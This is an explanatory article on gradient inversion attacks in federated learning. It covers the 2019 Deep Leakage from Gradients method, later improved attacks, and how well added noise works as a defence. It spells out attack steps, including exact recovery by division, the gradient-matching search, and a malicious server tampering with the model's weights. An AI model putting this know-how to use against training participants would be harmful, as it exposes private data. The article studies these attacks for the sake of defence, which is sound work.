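# Deep Leakage from Gradients (2019) and the limits of adding noise to protect training data

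## Training on shared gradients, and why it was thought private

Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG) is an attack on machine-learning systems in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed that someone who receives one party's gradient, the numbers that party shares to train the model, can sometimes reconstruct the images or sentences that produced it. They also found that adding random noise to the gradients before sending them stopped the attack only when the noise was large enough to badly damage the model's accuracy. Both results depend on how joint training works and how much of it an attacker can see.

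### Gradients and batches

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures the error of the output. The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which shows how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. For example, if an entry is 0.5, raising its parameter by 0.001 raises the error by about 0.0005. Training lowers the error by subtracting from each parameter a small multiple of its gradient entry. Shokri and Shmatikov (2015), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, write this rule as w := w − α ∂E/∂w, where w is a parameter, E is the error, and α, the learning rate, sets the step size.

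Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would be slow, so training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples. The gradient comes from a single photograph only when the batch size is one. In a batch of 32, each photograph contributes a thirty-second of the average, and anyone trying to recover one photograph has to separate it from the other 31.

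A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, which can be far more than the number of values in the data used to compute it. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained a small digit-recognition network with 199,210 parameters on images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The gradient of one image therefore has about 254 entries per pixel. This is enough to encode the image, but size alone does not make the image recoverable. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inverting Gradients* that the relation between image and gradient is non-linear and may be badly conditioned, meaning that tiny differences between gradients can correspond to large differences between images.

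### A round of federated learning

In federated learning, a method named by McMahan and colleagues at Google, participants keep their data and send only gradients or model updates to a server. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran it on Android phones. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network report to the server that they are available. The server picks a few hundred and sends each the current parameters with instructions for training. Each phone trains on its own stored data and returns an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round. Training a next-word predictor with about 1.4 million parameters for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, took 3,000 rounds over five days and used data from 1.5 million users.

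What a phone sends depends on the training scheme. In the simpler one, federated SGD (FedSGD), each phone k computes one gradient g_k at the current parameters, and the server subtracts a weighted average of these gradients, multiplied by the learning rate, from the model's parameters. In federated averaging (FedAvg), each phone takes many steps before sending its new parameters to the server. With n examples, batches of size B and E passes through the data, it takes E·n/B steps, so 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes give 240 steps. The server can subtract the old parameters from the new ones, but the difference combines 240 gradients, and the phone computed all but the first at intermediate parameters that the server never receives.

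McMahan and colleagues defined FedSGD so that each phone computes one gradient over all of its data. Later writers often use the term for a gradient over less data. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), for example, defines it with a gradient over one sampled batch, which is the kind Zhu and colleagues attacked. Google's production system, however, mainly used FedAvg.

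### Who might be looking

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from a shared gradient or model update, and the server is the obvious place to attempt it. An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. Geiping and colleagues assume that such a server can store and analyse each user's updates separately, but cannot change the model's architecture or send out parameters that training did not produce. Users could not detect the attack, because they would receive only what normal training produces. A malicious server alters the model or the protocol to make updates reveal more, and Geiping and colleagues consider the attack "near-trivial" under those conditions.

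In some distributed training, machines pass gradients directly to their neighbours instead of sending them to a server. Zhu and colleagues consider this arrangement worse for privacy, because any participant can attack its neighbours.

A participant in server-run training sees less. It receives the shared model before and after each round, so it can subtract one from the other and remove its own contribution to get the combined update of everyone else. If there are two participants, this is exactly the other one's update, but if there are a hundred, it is a mixture of 99 updates.

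Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the participants' updates. It was optional in Google's system. In *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), Yang, Andrew and colleagues trained a model for Gboard's search suggestions with about 100 phones a round. They used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person, and acknowledged that users had to trust the server with their individual updates.

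### Why sharing seemed safe

In Google's public announcement, *Federated Learning*, McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote that only a "small focused update" would leave the phone, and that the method worked "all while ensuring privacy". McMahan and colleagues gave the technical argument in their paper. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, an update cannot contain more information about the training data than the data itself, and they added that updates "will generally contain much less". The server could also discard each update immediately after use, so no archive of personal data would build up. Shokri and Shmatikov had another reason for confidence, because participants in their system could share as little as 1% of their parameters and still reach 98.71% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.17% with all the data in one place. They described the remaining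 leakage as merely "indirect".

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that an update cannot contain more information than the data. The update could still contain all of it. "Much less" was an expectation about typical cases, and none of these papers reported a measurement to support it. Discarding updates promptly protects against an attacker who breaks in later, but not against a server that reads them as they arrive.

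Zhu and colleagues write that before their work, people generally believed gradients were safe to share. That seems fair for the public message and for much of applied machine learning, but less so for the people who designed federated learning. McMahan and colleagues warned in a footnote that for some simple text models the gradient reveals exactly which words a user has typed, and that attacks on denser networks were "still possible". *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) acknowledged that "a user might still wonder what information remains". These doubts have since become the standard view. A literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that keeping data on the device does not by itself ensure privacy.

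### What had already leaked before 2019

For a single neuron, simple algebra can recover the input from the gradient. If the neuron multiplies an input x by weights w and adds a bias b, its squared error is (w·x + b − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient of this error is 2(w·x + b − y)·x with respect to w and 2(w·x + b − y) with respect to b. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly, provided the error is not zero. Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, had already warned that local data could leak to an honest-but-curious server in the system of Shokri and Shmatikov. A single division is not enough for deep networks and larger batches, so it was reasonable to suppose that they hid the input much better.

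Text models leak more directly. Their first layer, the embedding layer, stores one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and a batch produces non-zero gradients only in the rows of words that occur in it. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used this to test whether a given text or list of visited places had been in the training data. The attacker, a fellow participant, checks whether all the words or places in the candidate appear in a single batch. The test never missed a true member. On location data its precision, the share of positive answers that were correct, was 0.99 with batches of 100 but fell to 0.62 with batches of 2,000, because a large batch contains so many places that wrong candidates match too. The gradients also don't show word order, so the attacker learns which words are in a batch but has to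 guess the sentences.

Melis and colleagues could also detect whether a batch had a property that the model was not being trained to recognise. The attacker collects examples with and without the property, computes the current model's gradients on batches of each, and trains a classifier to distinguish them. The attacker then applies the classifier to the other participant's updates. When the model was being trained to distinguish men from women, the classifier identified batches of photographs of Black people with an AUC of 1.0 (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect), although the gender and race labels were almost uncorrelated. In other runs, the attack could identify the stretch of training in which a particular person's face had appeared. These results came from a setting that favoured the attacker, with only two participants and the attacker holding as much similar data as the victim. On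 image tasks, the scores declined once more than a dozen or so participants took part.

None of these attacks produces a picture. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) came closer with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real. The attacker, again a participant, uses the shared model as the second network and trains a generator until the model assigns its images to the victim's private class. The attacker then adds these images to the joint training under a false label, which makes the victim's model learn, and so reveal, finer distinctions. When the class was one woman's face, the generated image closely resembled her, but Hitaj and colleagues stress that it was not in the training set.

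Melis and colleagues thought this attack showed less than it seemed to, because all photographs of one person look alike, as do most handwritten nines, so a typical member of the class will resemble any actual member. When they ran a similar attack on the class "female" in a gender classifier, it produced a generic woman's face that did not indicate which women were in the data. The attack also assumes that one participant holds every example of the class, and they knew of no real deployment where this was so. Zhu and colleagues later called the earlier leaks "shallow", in contrast to their own method, which tries to recover the particular image or sentence.

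### Measuring the noise and the damage

To add noise to a gradient, a participant adds a new random number to each entry before sending the gradient. Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, while Laplacian noise follows a curve with a sharper peak and fatter tails, so more of its values are very small and a few are very large.

For noise centred on zero, the variance is the average of the squared draws, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Only the standard deviation is in the same units as the gradient. About 68% of Gaussian draws lie within one standard deviation of zero, and 95% within two. A variance of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, and a variance of 0.0001 to a standard deviation of 0.01. Zhu and colleagues say in their introduction that noise becomes a good defence at a "scale" above 0.01, but in describing their experiments they say a variance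 above 0.01. A reader who takes "scale" to mean standard deviation will add noise that is ten times too weak.

The effect of noise depends on the length of the gradient it is added to. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each of 1.4 million entries has a total length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 118. Geiping and colleagues observed that gradients are much shorter in a trained network than in an untrained one, so a fixed amount of noise becomes larger relative to the gradient as training goes on.

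For the quality of a reconstructed image, the simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE).

A low MSE and a high PSNR both mean a close match. An MSE of 0.01, a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range, corresponds to a PSNR of 20 dB, and each further 10 dB means an MSE ten times smaller. Zhu and colleagues reported an MSE below 0.03 (a PSNR above about 15 dB) for their attack, compared with more than 0.2 (below 7 dB) for an earlier method based on generative networks.

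Values from different papers are rarely comparable. Geiping and colleagues ran the type of attack Zhu and colleagues had used on a small network, with the same 100 images each time, and it averaged 46 dB when the network was untrained and 13 dB when it was trained. On a larger trained network, it averaged 7 dB. A paper can therefore report a strong or weak attack depending on when in training it takes the gradient. The scores also don't always match how good the images look. When Geiping and colleagues used their own improved attack on the larger network, the reconstructions averaged 14 dB from the trained version and 20 dB from the untrained one, yet the 14 dB images looked better. An object that is sharp but in the wrong part of the frame scores badly on every pixel, even though a viewer can still recognize it.

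## How the 2019 attack recovers images and text

Zhu and colleagues recover data by making up an image, computing its gradient, and repeatedly adjusting the image until its gradient matches the one a participant sent. For some networks, the attacker can skip this search and compute the input exactly with a single division.

### Exact recovery by division

The division that recovers the input of a single neuron with a squared error works for any loss, and for any neuron in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives the layer's whole input x. The neuron's weights w and bias b affect the loss L only through z = w·x + b, the value passed on to the rest of the network. If δ is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the chain rule gives

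∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ.

The weight gradient is therefore the input multiplied by a single number, δ, and the bias gradient is δ itself. Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and δ is −0.3. The participant sends a weight gradient of (−0.06, −0.24, −0.15) and a bias gradient of −0.3, and dividing the first by the second recovers the input. The attacker does not need to know the label, the loss function or the later layers, because they affect these four numbers only through δ, which the division cancels. *R-GAP* (2020), a later attack paper, credits Phong and colleagues with discovering this use of the bias gradient.

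The division fails if δ is zero. Many networks apply the ReLU function to z, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) notes that the input must therefore activate the neuron, meaning that z must be positive. This requirement is easy to meet in practice, because one active neuron is enough and about half are active when training starts.

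Geiping and colleagues extended the result to several layers in their Proposition 3.1. It covers any network with a fully connected layer that has a bias and is preceded only by other fully connected layers, with or without biases. If the loss has a non-zero derivative with respect to at least one output of each of these layers, the gradient uniquely determines the network's input. The proof works backwards from the layer with the bias, whose input is found by division. The attacker then uses that layer's known weights to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of its input. These entries are the outputs of the previous layer, so the derivatives can be used in place of a bias gradient there, and another division gives that layer's input. Repeating this recovers the original data. In their reply to reviewers, *Author Response for "Inverting Gradients"*, they say they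 also ran the attack on fully connected networks and recovered the data in full, but left this out of the paper because it only confirmed the proof.

Most image classifiers start with convolutional layers rather than fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. The gradient of those weights sums the contributions from every position, so division returns a weighted mixture of image patches. Most classifiers end with a fully connected layer, but division there returns only the values entering that layer, which summarize the image.

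Batches cause a similar problem even in fully connected layers. Suppose the batch also contains a second example, (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), with a δ of −0.1. The two weight gradients add up to (−0.12, −0.28, −0.16) and the two bias gradients to −0.4. Dividing the weight total by the bias total gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), which is three quarters of the first example plus one quarter of the second. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them halves both totals and gives the same result. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes separating such mixtures as the central challenge for attacks of this kind.

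*SPEAR* (2024) can recover the inputs exactly for moderate batches. Each neuron's weight gradient is a different mixture of the same b inputs, so standard linear algebra can find the space the inputs span, but not the inputs themselves. To find those, the method uses the ReLU function, which leaves about half of the neurons inactive for each image. A correct guess at one image's δ values therefore contains many zeros, while a wrong guess blends several images and contains few. The algorithm picks b − 1 neurons at random, computes the guess they imply, and keeps it if it has enough zeros. The guess is right when one image leaves all the chosen neurons inactive. For a batch of 25 this happens about once in 670,000 tries, and the odds roughly halve with each further image. On a graphics processor the method still recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs exactly, in around a minute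 each, from fully connected networks up to nine layers deep.

### Reading the label from the last layer

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to a class's score is that class's probability p, except for the correct class, where it is p − 1, so only the correct class has a negative derivative. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the derivatives are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1.

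In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used this to read the label from a shared gradient. Participants send the last layer's weight gradient, not the derivatives for the scores. This gradient has one row per class, and each row is that class's derivative multiplied by the values entering the layer. After a ReLU or a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function), those values are never negative, so the negative row belongs to the correct class. After other functions, the signs within a row can vary, but the correct class's row still points in the opposite direction to all the others.

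The rule works for any network with this loss, at any stage of training, but only for the gradient of a single example, because in a batch each row averages positive and negative contributions. The label alone can be sensitive. For example, if a model classifies medical scans by diagnosis, the attacker learns the diagnosis without recovering the scan.

### Searching for data with the same gradient

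DLG works on networks for which no such formula is available. The attacker knows the model and its current parameters, as every participant does, and has received a gradient g from the victim. The attack then has four steps:

1. Draw a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute the dummy gradient g′ that the model produces from x′ and y′.
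3. Measure the squared distance D = ‖g′ − g‖², which means subtracting the two gradients entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up.
4. Change x′ and y′ slightly to make D smaller, and return to step 2.

In its simplest form, step 4 is x′ ← x′ − η ∂D/∂x′, where η sets the step size, and y′ is updated the same way. The attack adjusts the dummy data while keeping the model's parameters fixed, which is the reverse of ordinary training. The dummy label is a list of numbers, one per class, that a softmax turns into probabilities, so the search can move gradually from one class to another. Zhu and colleagues released a version with fewer than 20 lines of code.

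In the earlier example, the neuron's real gradient, with the bias entry last, is (−0.06, −0.24, −0.15, −0.3). A dummy input of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with a δ of −0.2 gives (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2), so D is 0.0337. D can reach zero only if δ is −0.3 and the dummy input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), which is the real input. A perfect match therefore guarantees a perfect copy for this neuron, but nobody has proved this for deep networks in general. *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (2023) has to assume that only one input minimises the distance, and acknowledges that exact recovery may not be feasible in non-linear deep networks.

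D is calculated from first derivatives of the loss, so finding how to lower it requires second derivatives. This is awkward with ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines meeting at a corner, because the second derivative is zero along the lines and undefined at the corner. Zhu and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates how the slope is changing from its recent steps. Here that means approximating third derivatives of the loss, which Geiping and colleagues consider difficult in ReLU networks.

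Zhu and colleagues found the basic method too slow for batches. They suspected that the order of the examples was the cause. The average gradient is the same in any order, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions, and the search may be pulled between them. They therefore updated one dummy example at a time, cycling through the batch. On small photographs, the attack then needed 270 iterations for one image, 602 for two, 1,173 for four and 2,711 for eight. Iterations per image rose only from 270 for a single image to 339 for a batch of eight. They nevertheless reported that the method worked only for batches of up to eight and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

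*R-GAP* traces gradient matching, the basic idea behind DLG, to a slightly earlier paper by Zhibo Wang and colleagues, who recovered single images from a four-layer network and cleaned them up with a generative network. Zhu and colleagues, however, describe DLG as the first algorithm to obtain private training data from gradients. DLG also recovers the label, handles small batches and needs no generative network.

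### What Zhu and colleagues tested

For the image experiments, Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network. They replaced its ReLU activations with sigmoid so that second derivatives would exist everywhere, and removed its strides, which make a filter skip positions and so discard spatial detail. All the networks had random weights. The attack ran for 1,200 iterations on images and 100 on text.

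Deep Leakage from Gradients tested the attack on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) and faces (LFW). Digits on a plain background were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations. The recovered images looked almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels, and the mean squared error (MSE) stayed below 0.03 on all four datasets. The earlier method based on generative networks produced a recognisable 9 from the house numbers, but not the 9 in the training data, and it failed completely on CIFAR-100.

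The comparison favours DLG because the earlier method was designed to generate a typical member of a class, while MSE penalises any difference from the particular image. An MSE just below the 0.03 bound would also mean a typical error of about 17% of the brightness range per pixel, so the printed examples support the claim of "pixel-wise accurate" recovery better than the bound does.

For text, Zhu and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, using three sentences from the NeurIPS conference website. Words are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually, so the attack adjusts their embeddings instead, and at the end replaces each one with the word whose embedding is closest. After 10 iterations the output was still mostly gibberish. After 20, the first two sentences were readable with a few wrong words, and the phrase "annual conference" had appeared in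 the third. After 30, all three were nearly perfect. An embedding layer's gradient directly reveals only an unordered list of words, so recovering whole sentences is a much more serious leak, but a test on three chosen sentences doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds.

Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training, but they had tested only untrained networks, which may have been unusually easy targets. Wang, Hugh and Li (2023) found in *More than Enough is Too Much* that the released code draws the starting weights evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. PyTorch, the software the code uses, by default draws them from −0.1 to 0.1 for a layer with 100 inputs, and from a narrower range for layers with more inputs. Recovered images were much noisier with the default weights. In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language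 Models*, Wang and Li raise a similar concern about text attacks. The implementations they inspected computed the victim's gradient without dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero and is normally used in real training.

The attack was also less reliable than the paper suggests. Zhao and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on each of three datasets, with a small untrained network and 300 iterations per run. It found the right label in 89.9% of runs on MNIST, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on LFW, while their own rule for identifying the label was right every time. Fixing the label first also improved the images, because the search then had to find only the input. In one example with a face, their method took 90 iterations to reach a quality that the original attack reached after 200.

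Users of the code had trouble too. In the comments on a version that Lyken17 posted on GitHub, one user's log shows the distance falling from 117 to 0.0004 in 80 iterations, then jumping to 214 and staying there. Someone replied blaming the optimiser, L-BFGS. Another user reported that the attack failed on a ResNet even after replacing ReLU and removing the strides. These are anecdotes, but later experiments also suggested that the optimiser was a problem.

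### The reviewers' objection

Zhu and colleagues submitted the paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which published the reviews. Reviewer 2 liked the method's simplicity but thought it attacked a "contrived setting". The paper assumed that the attacker receives the gradient of one small batch, while participants in federated learning usually send the result of many local steps. Machines in a computing cluster do exchange gradients at every step, but the reviewer argued that an attacker there may already have access to the raw data. The reviewer also asked how Zhu and colleagues had chosen the images shown and whether the attack worked later in training.

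The meta-reviewer of "Deep Leakage from Gradients" repeated the concern about batches and called the paper a "borderline case", but leaned towards acceptance because some companies were adopting federated learning on the assumption that it provided privacy. Showing that this assumption could be wrong might affect their choices.

Both assessments seem right. A single counterexample, even an artificial one, is enough to refute the belief that gradients are safe to share. But the objection limits what the counterexample implies for systems such as Google's, which mostly sent the result of many local steps. Some arrangements fall between the reviewer's two cases. For example, hospitals that train a model together might exchange gradients at every step without having access to each other's records, which would make the paper's setting realistic for them.

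### Trained networks and a better search

Geiping and colleagues tested the original method outside its favourable setting. They used the first 100 images from the validation set of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They tested two networks, the small, smooth one from Zhu and colleagues' released code and a larger ResNet with ReLU. The search can fail from a bad starting point, so they gave the original method 16 attempts per image on the small network and eight on the ResNet. They gave their own method only one. The table shows the average PSNR in decibels.

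| Attack | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance with L-BFGS (as in DLG) | 46.25 | 13.24 | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| Cosine distance with Adam (Geiping and colleagues) | 18.00 | 18.08 | 19.83 | 13.95 |

The original method was by far the better of the two on the small untrained network, with a typical error of about 0.5% of the brightness range. Its error rose to about 22% once the network was trained. It did badly on the ResNet even before training. Geiping and colleagues explain in their author response that the small network is smooth and has a large linear layer, which makes it ideal for L-BFGS but unrealistic.

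Training makes the attack harder partly because it shortens the gradients. If a model fitted several images so well that their gradients were all zero, no attacker could tell the images apart, but this rarely happens in practice. Geiping and colleagues argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction contains more information about the example itself. They therefore compared directions only, by minimising

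1 − ⟨g′, g⟩ / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + α TV(x′).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which equals 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) point the same way, so the first two terms of the formula give zero, even though the squared distance between them is about 24.5. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth images over speckled ones, and α sets its weight. It is a simple prior, an assumption about what images usually look like. Geiping and colleagues also restricted pixels to the valid range and assumed that the attacker knew the label. They replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a common optimiser for training neural networks, and gave it only the signs of the derivatives.

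Changing the optimiser mattered more than changing the objective. On ten images and a trained ResNet-18, the full method averaged 20.12 dB. Going back to the L-BFGS optimiser lowered this to 5.13 dB, while going back to squared distance lowered it to 15.13 dB. Removing total variation lowered it only slightly, to 19.96 dB. Ten images is a small sample, but the drop with L-BFGS is large enough to suggest that much of the original attack's difficulty with realistic networks came from its optimiser.

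With the improved method, Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer network. To avoid handpicking, they used every thousandth image in the validation set. The attack recovered two clear pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, but almost nothing usable from a picture of a black swan. Objects often appeared twice or in the wrong place, and the lettering on an ambulance was unreadable. Some details, such as feathers that were bluer than in the original, came from what the model had learned about a class in general, not from the photograph. The overall picture usually came from the victim's image, but an attacker could not rely on the fine detail.

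Geiping and colleagues also addressed the reviewer's point about batches and repeated steps. From the average gradient of 100 small photographs, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but the five best clearly showed the objects in them. In the author response, Geiping's team asks whether anyone would consider 100 private photos secure if five leaked. Several local steps did not stop the attack either. With eight images in a single batch, its reconstructions averaged 16.49 dB after one pass and 16.58 dB after five. These multi-step tests used an untrained network, and the team avoided batches with two images of the same class, so the tests do not establish how well the attack works in production.

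A malicious server could make a trained network easier to attack by swapping two rows of the last layer's weights before sending out the model. The model would then mix up two classes, which would raise its error on them and make the gradients large again. Geiping and colleagues found that this swap made reconstruction reliable and would be hard for users to detect.

### How much a success or a failure proves

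A successful reconstruction proves that the gradient contained enough information to recover that image, given what the attacker already knew. It does not show how often the attack would succeed on other images. To estimate that rate, researchers need many images chosen without regard to the outcome, and a network and training scheme like those used in practice. The 1,000 runs by Zhao and colleagues meet the first condition but not the second.

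Researchers can compute scores such as MSE and PSNR because they have the original image. An attacker doesn't, and can measure only how closely the gradients match. The attacker can be certain of the result when the network is fully connected and the gradient comes from a single example, but with a deep network, a close match is good evidence but not proof. The attacker may then have to judge by whether the image looks plausible.

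A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. On the trained ResNet, the improved method scored about 7 dB higher than the original on the same images. The networks and the data had not changed, so the original method had missed information that the gradients contained. The limits that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2019, eight images per batch and 64 × 64 pixels, were exceeded in less than a year. Geiping and colleagues warn that an attack that fails with default settings "is no guarantee for security", since the best settings depend on the situation and an attacker with more computing power can make more attempts. The same warning applies to defences, including added noise, which Zhu and colleagues judged by whether their own attack still produced recognisable images.

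## The 2019 test of added noise

Zhu and colleagues tested noise as a defence by adding it to gradients and then running their attack on the result. They used Gaussian and Laplacian noise centred on zero, at levels of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Two of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers had asked how much such noise reduces accuracy. One of them noted that stopping the attack is easy if a defence leaves accuracy intact. The published paper gives an accuracy for each level.

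### Accuracy at each noise level

The table shows the CIFAR-100 accuracies with Gaussian noise. Those with Laplacian noise were almost the same.

| Noise level | Accuracy | Points lost | Did the attack fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | – | No |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | 0.7 | No |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | 3.0 | No |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | 31.0 | Yes |
| 0.1 | at most 1% | at least 75.3 | Yes |

At a noise variance of 0.001, the recovered images had visible flaws but were still recognisable. At 0.01, the attack failed, but the model lost about two fifths of its accuracy. At 0.1, the model was no more accurate than guessing among 100 classes, which is right 1% of the time.

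Zhu and colleagues concluded that the size of the noise matters much more than its type, although Laplacian noise protected slightly better at 0.001. They also concluded that noise stops the leak only once it starts to affect accuracy. But at 0.001 the model had already lost three points of accuracy and the attack still worked, so the trade-off was somewhat worse for the defender than they concluded. Of the other defences they tried, 16-bit precision failed and gradient pruning did best.

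Later papers don't always report the loss of accuracy correctly. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, report a drop of more than 30% "with CIFAR-10 tasks", but the 2019 table is for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is much easier. Their own undefended network scored 93.37% on it, so a loss of 31 points would leave about 62%, compared with 45% in the 2019 table. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, name the right dataset but add a loss of 10% on the LFW faces. That second figure must come from the other study they cite, since the 2019 table covers only CIFAR-100.

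### Missing training details

The two halves of the table describe different models. Zhu and colleagues attacked networks with random weights, which would score about 1% on CIFAR-100, so the 76.3% must come from a trained network. The table therefore compares the protection from noise at the start of training with the accuracy lost to noise over a whole training run. This comparison is reasonable if the participants use the same noise throughout, because an attacker can choose the easiest moment. But it doesn't show how much noise they would need later, when the attack is harder.

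Zhu and colleagues also don't describe the training behind the accuracies, such as the batch size, the learning rate or the number of participants. The number of participants could change the result a lot. Suppose 100 participants each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the server averages their gradients. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation in the average falls to 0.1/√100 = 0.01. An honest-but-curious server can still look at one participant's gradient, but the noise there has the full standard deviation of 0.1. With more participants, the same protection therefore reduces accuracy less. If the 45.3% comes from training on a single machine, it may greatly overstate how much accuracy a large federated system would lose.

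### Judging the attack by eye

Checking whether the recovered images are recognisable is a sensible first test, but it gives only a yes or no for each noise level, and a person looking at the raw output can miss a leak.

Kim and Park (2024), in *Random Gradient Masking as a Defensive Measure to Deep Leakage*, ran into this problem with a variant of the attack that infers the label first. The attack tended to darken images as it ran, and some dark pixels wrapped around to very bright values. Some results looked safely scrambled until Kim and Park raised the brightness, which revealed the original picture. They therefore made 20 brightened copies of each result and kept the one most similar to the original, as measured by SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

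On a ResNet-18, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 barely hindered the attack, with an SSIM of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on faces. At 0.25 the scores were 0.75 and 0.64, and at 0.5 they were 0.50 and 0.27. Kim and Park found that 0.25 already slowed training significantly. This supports the 2019 conclusion that noise strong enough to protect the data also harms training, but it doesn't support the 2019 threshold. A standard deviation of 0.25 is a variance of 0.0625, more than six times the level at which the original attack failed, yet the attack still recovered much of the image. The comparison is loose because the networks and optimisers differed.

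The 2019 test also used only one attack, and that attack often fails even without noise. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) tested it on 100 images from each of four datasets, with ten random starting points and a limit of 300 iterations. It recovered 75% of the images from CIFAR-10, 85% from CIFAR-100, 86% of the faces and 69% of the handwritten digits. A better starting point fixed most of the failures. The improved attack fills a small part of the dummy image, such as a quarter, with random values and repeats that pattern across the rest. It succeeded at least 97% of the time on every dataset.

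An attack that depends this much on its starting point can fail on a noisy gradient for reasons that have little to do with the noise. Attacks designed for noisy gradients have since recovered images at the noise level where the original attack failed.

### The gap between 0.001 and 0.01

Each noise level is ten times the previous one. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the attack goes from success to failure and accuracy falls from 73.3% to 45.3%. Zhu and colleagues didn't test any levels in between, where results would be most useful to someone choosing a noise level. The attack might already fail at 0.002, with accuracy only a few points lower, or it might keep working until accuracy has dropped sharply.

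*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) found some compromise between privacy and accuracy in a different setting. The task was to recognise handwritten letters and digits, and each participant trained on 50 images for ten passes before sending an update. Accuracy was measured after 250 rounds of training with ten participants per round.

| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise | Accuracy | Images recovered |
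|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 65.5% |
| 0.01 | 68.9% | 48.0% |
| 0.03 | 66.1% | 17.2% |

Noise that lowered accuracy by four points cut the leak by almost three quarters. That is a far better tradeoff than losing 31 points, but about nine of a participant's 50 images still leaked. These results suggest that protection increases gradually with noise, with no sharp line between safe and unsafe levels.

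Noise reduced model accuracy even less on census records. *TabLeak* (2022) used gradients from batches of 32 people to attack a small, fully connected network that predicts whether a person has a high income. Without noise, the attack recovered 79.3% of the entries in the records. With a noise scale of 0.01 it recovered 58.0%, which is no better than guessing from how common each value is in the population. At 0.1 it recovered 41.3%. The network's accuracy fell from 84.6% without noise to 84.4% at the smaller scale and 84.1% at the larger one.

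This contradicts the 2019 conclusion if that conclusion is read as a general rule. But the task was easy. A model that always predicts "lower" is right about 76% of the time, because about that share of the people in this dataset have the lower income. Half a point is about 6% of the network's improvement over that baseline. *TabLeak* also found that smaller batches needed more noise, so a level that protects a batch of 32 may not protect a single record.

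### Variance or standard deviation

These comparisons also depend on whether the 2019 noise levels are variances or standard deviations, since Zhu and colleagues use both "scale" and "variance" for them. For Laplacian noise, "scale" usually means the parameter b in the variance formula 2b², so a scale of 0.1 is a variance of 0.02.

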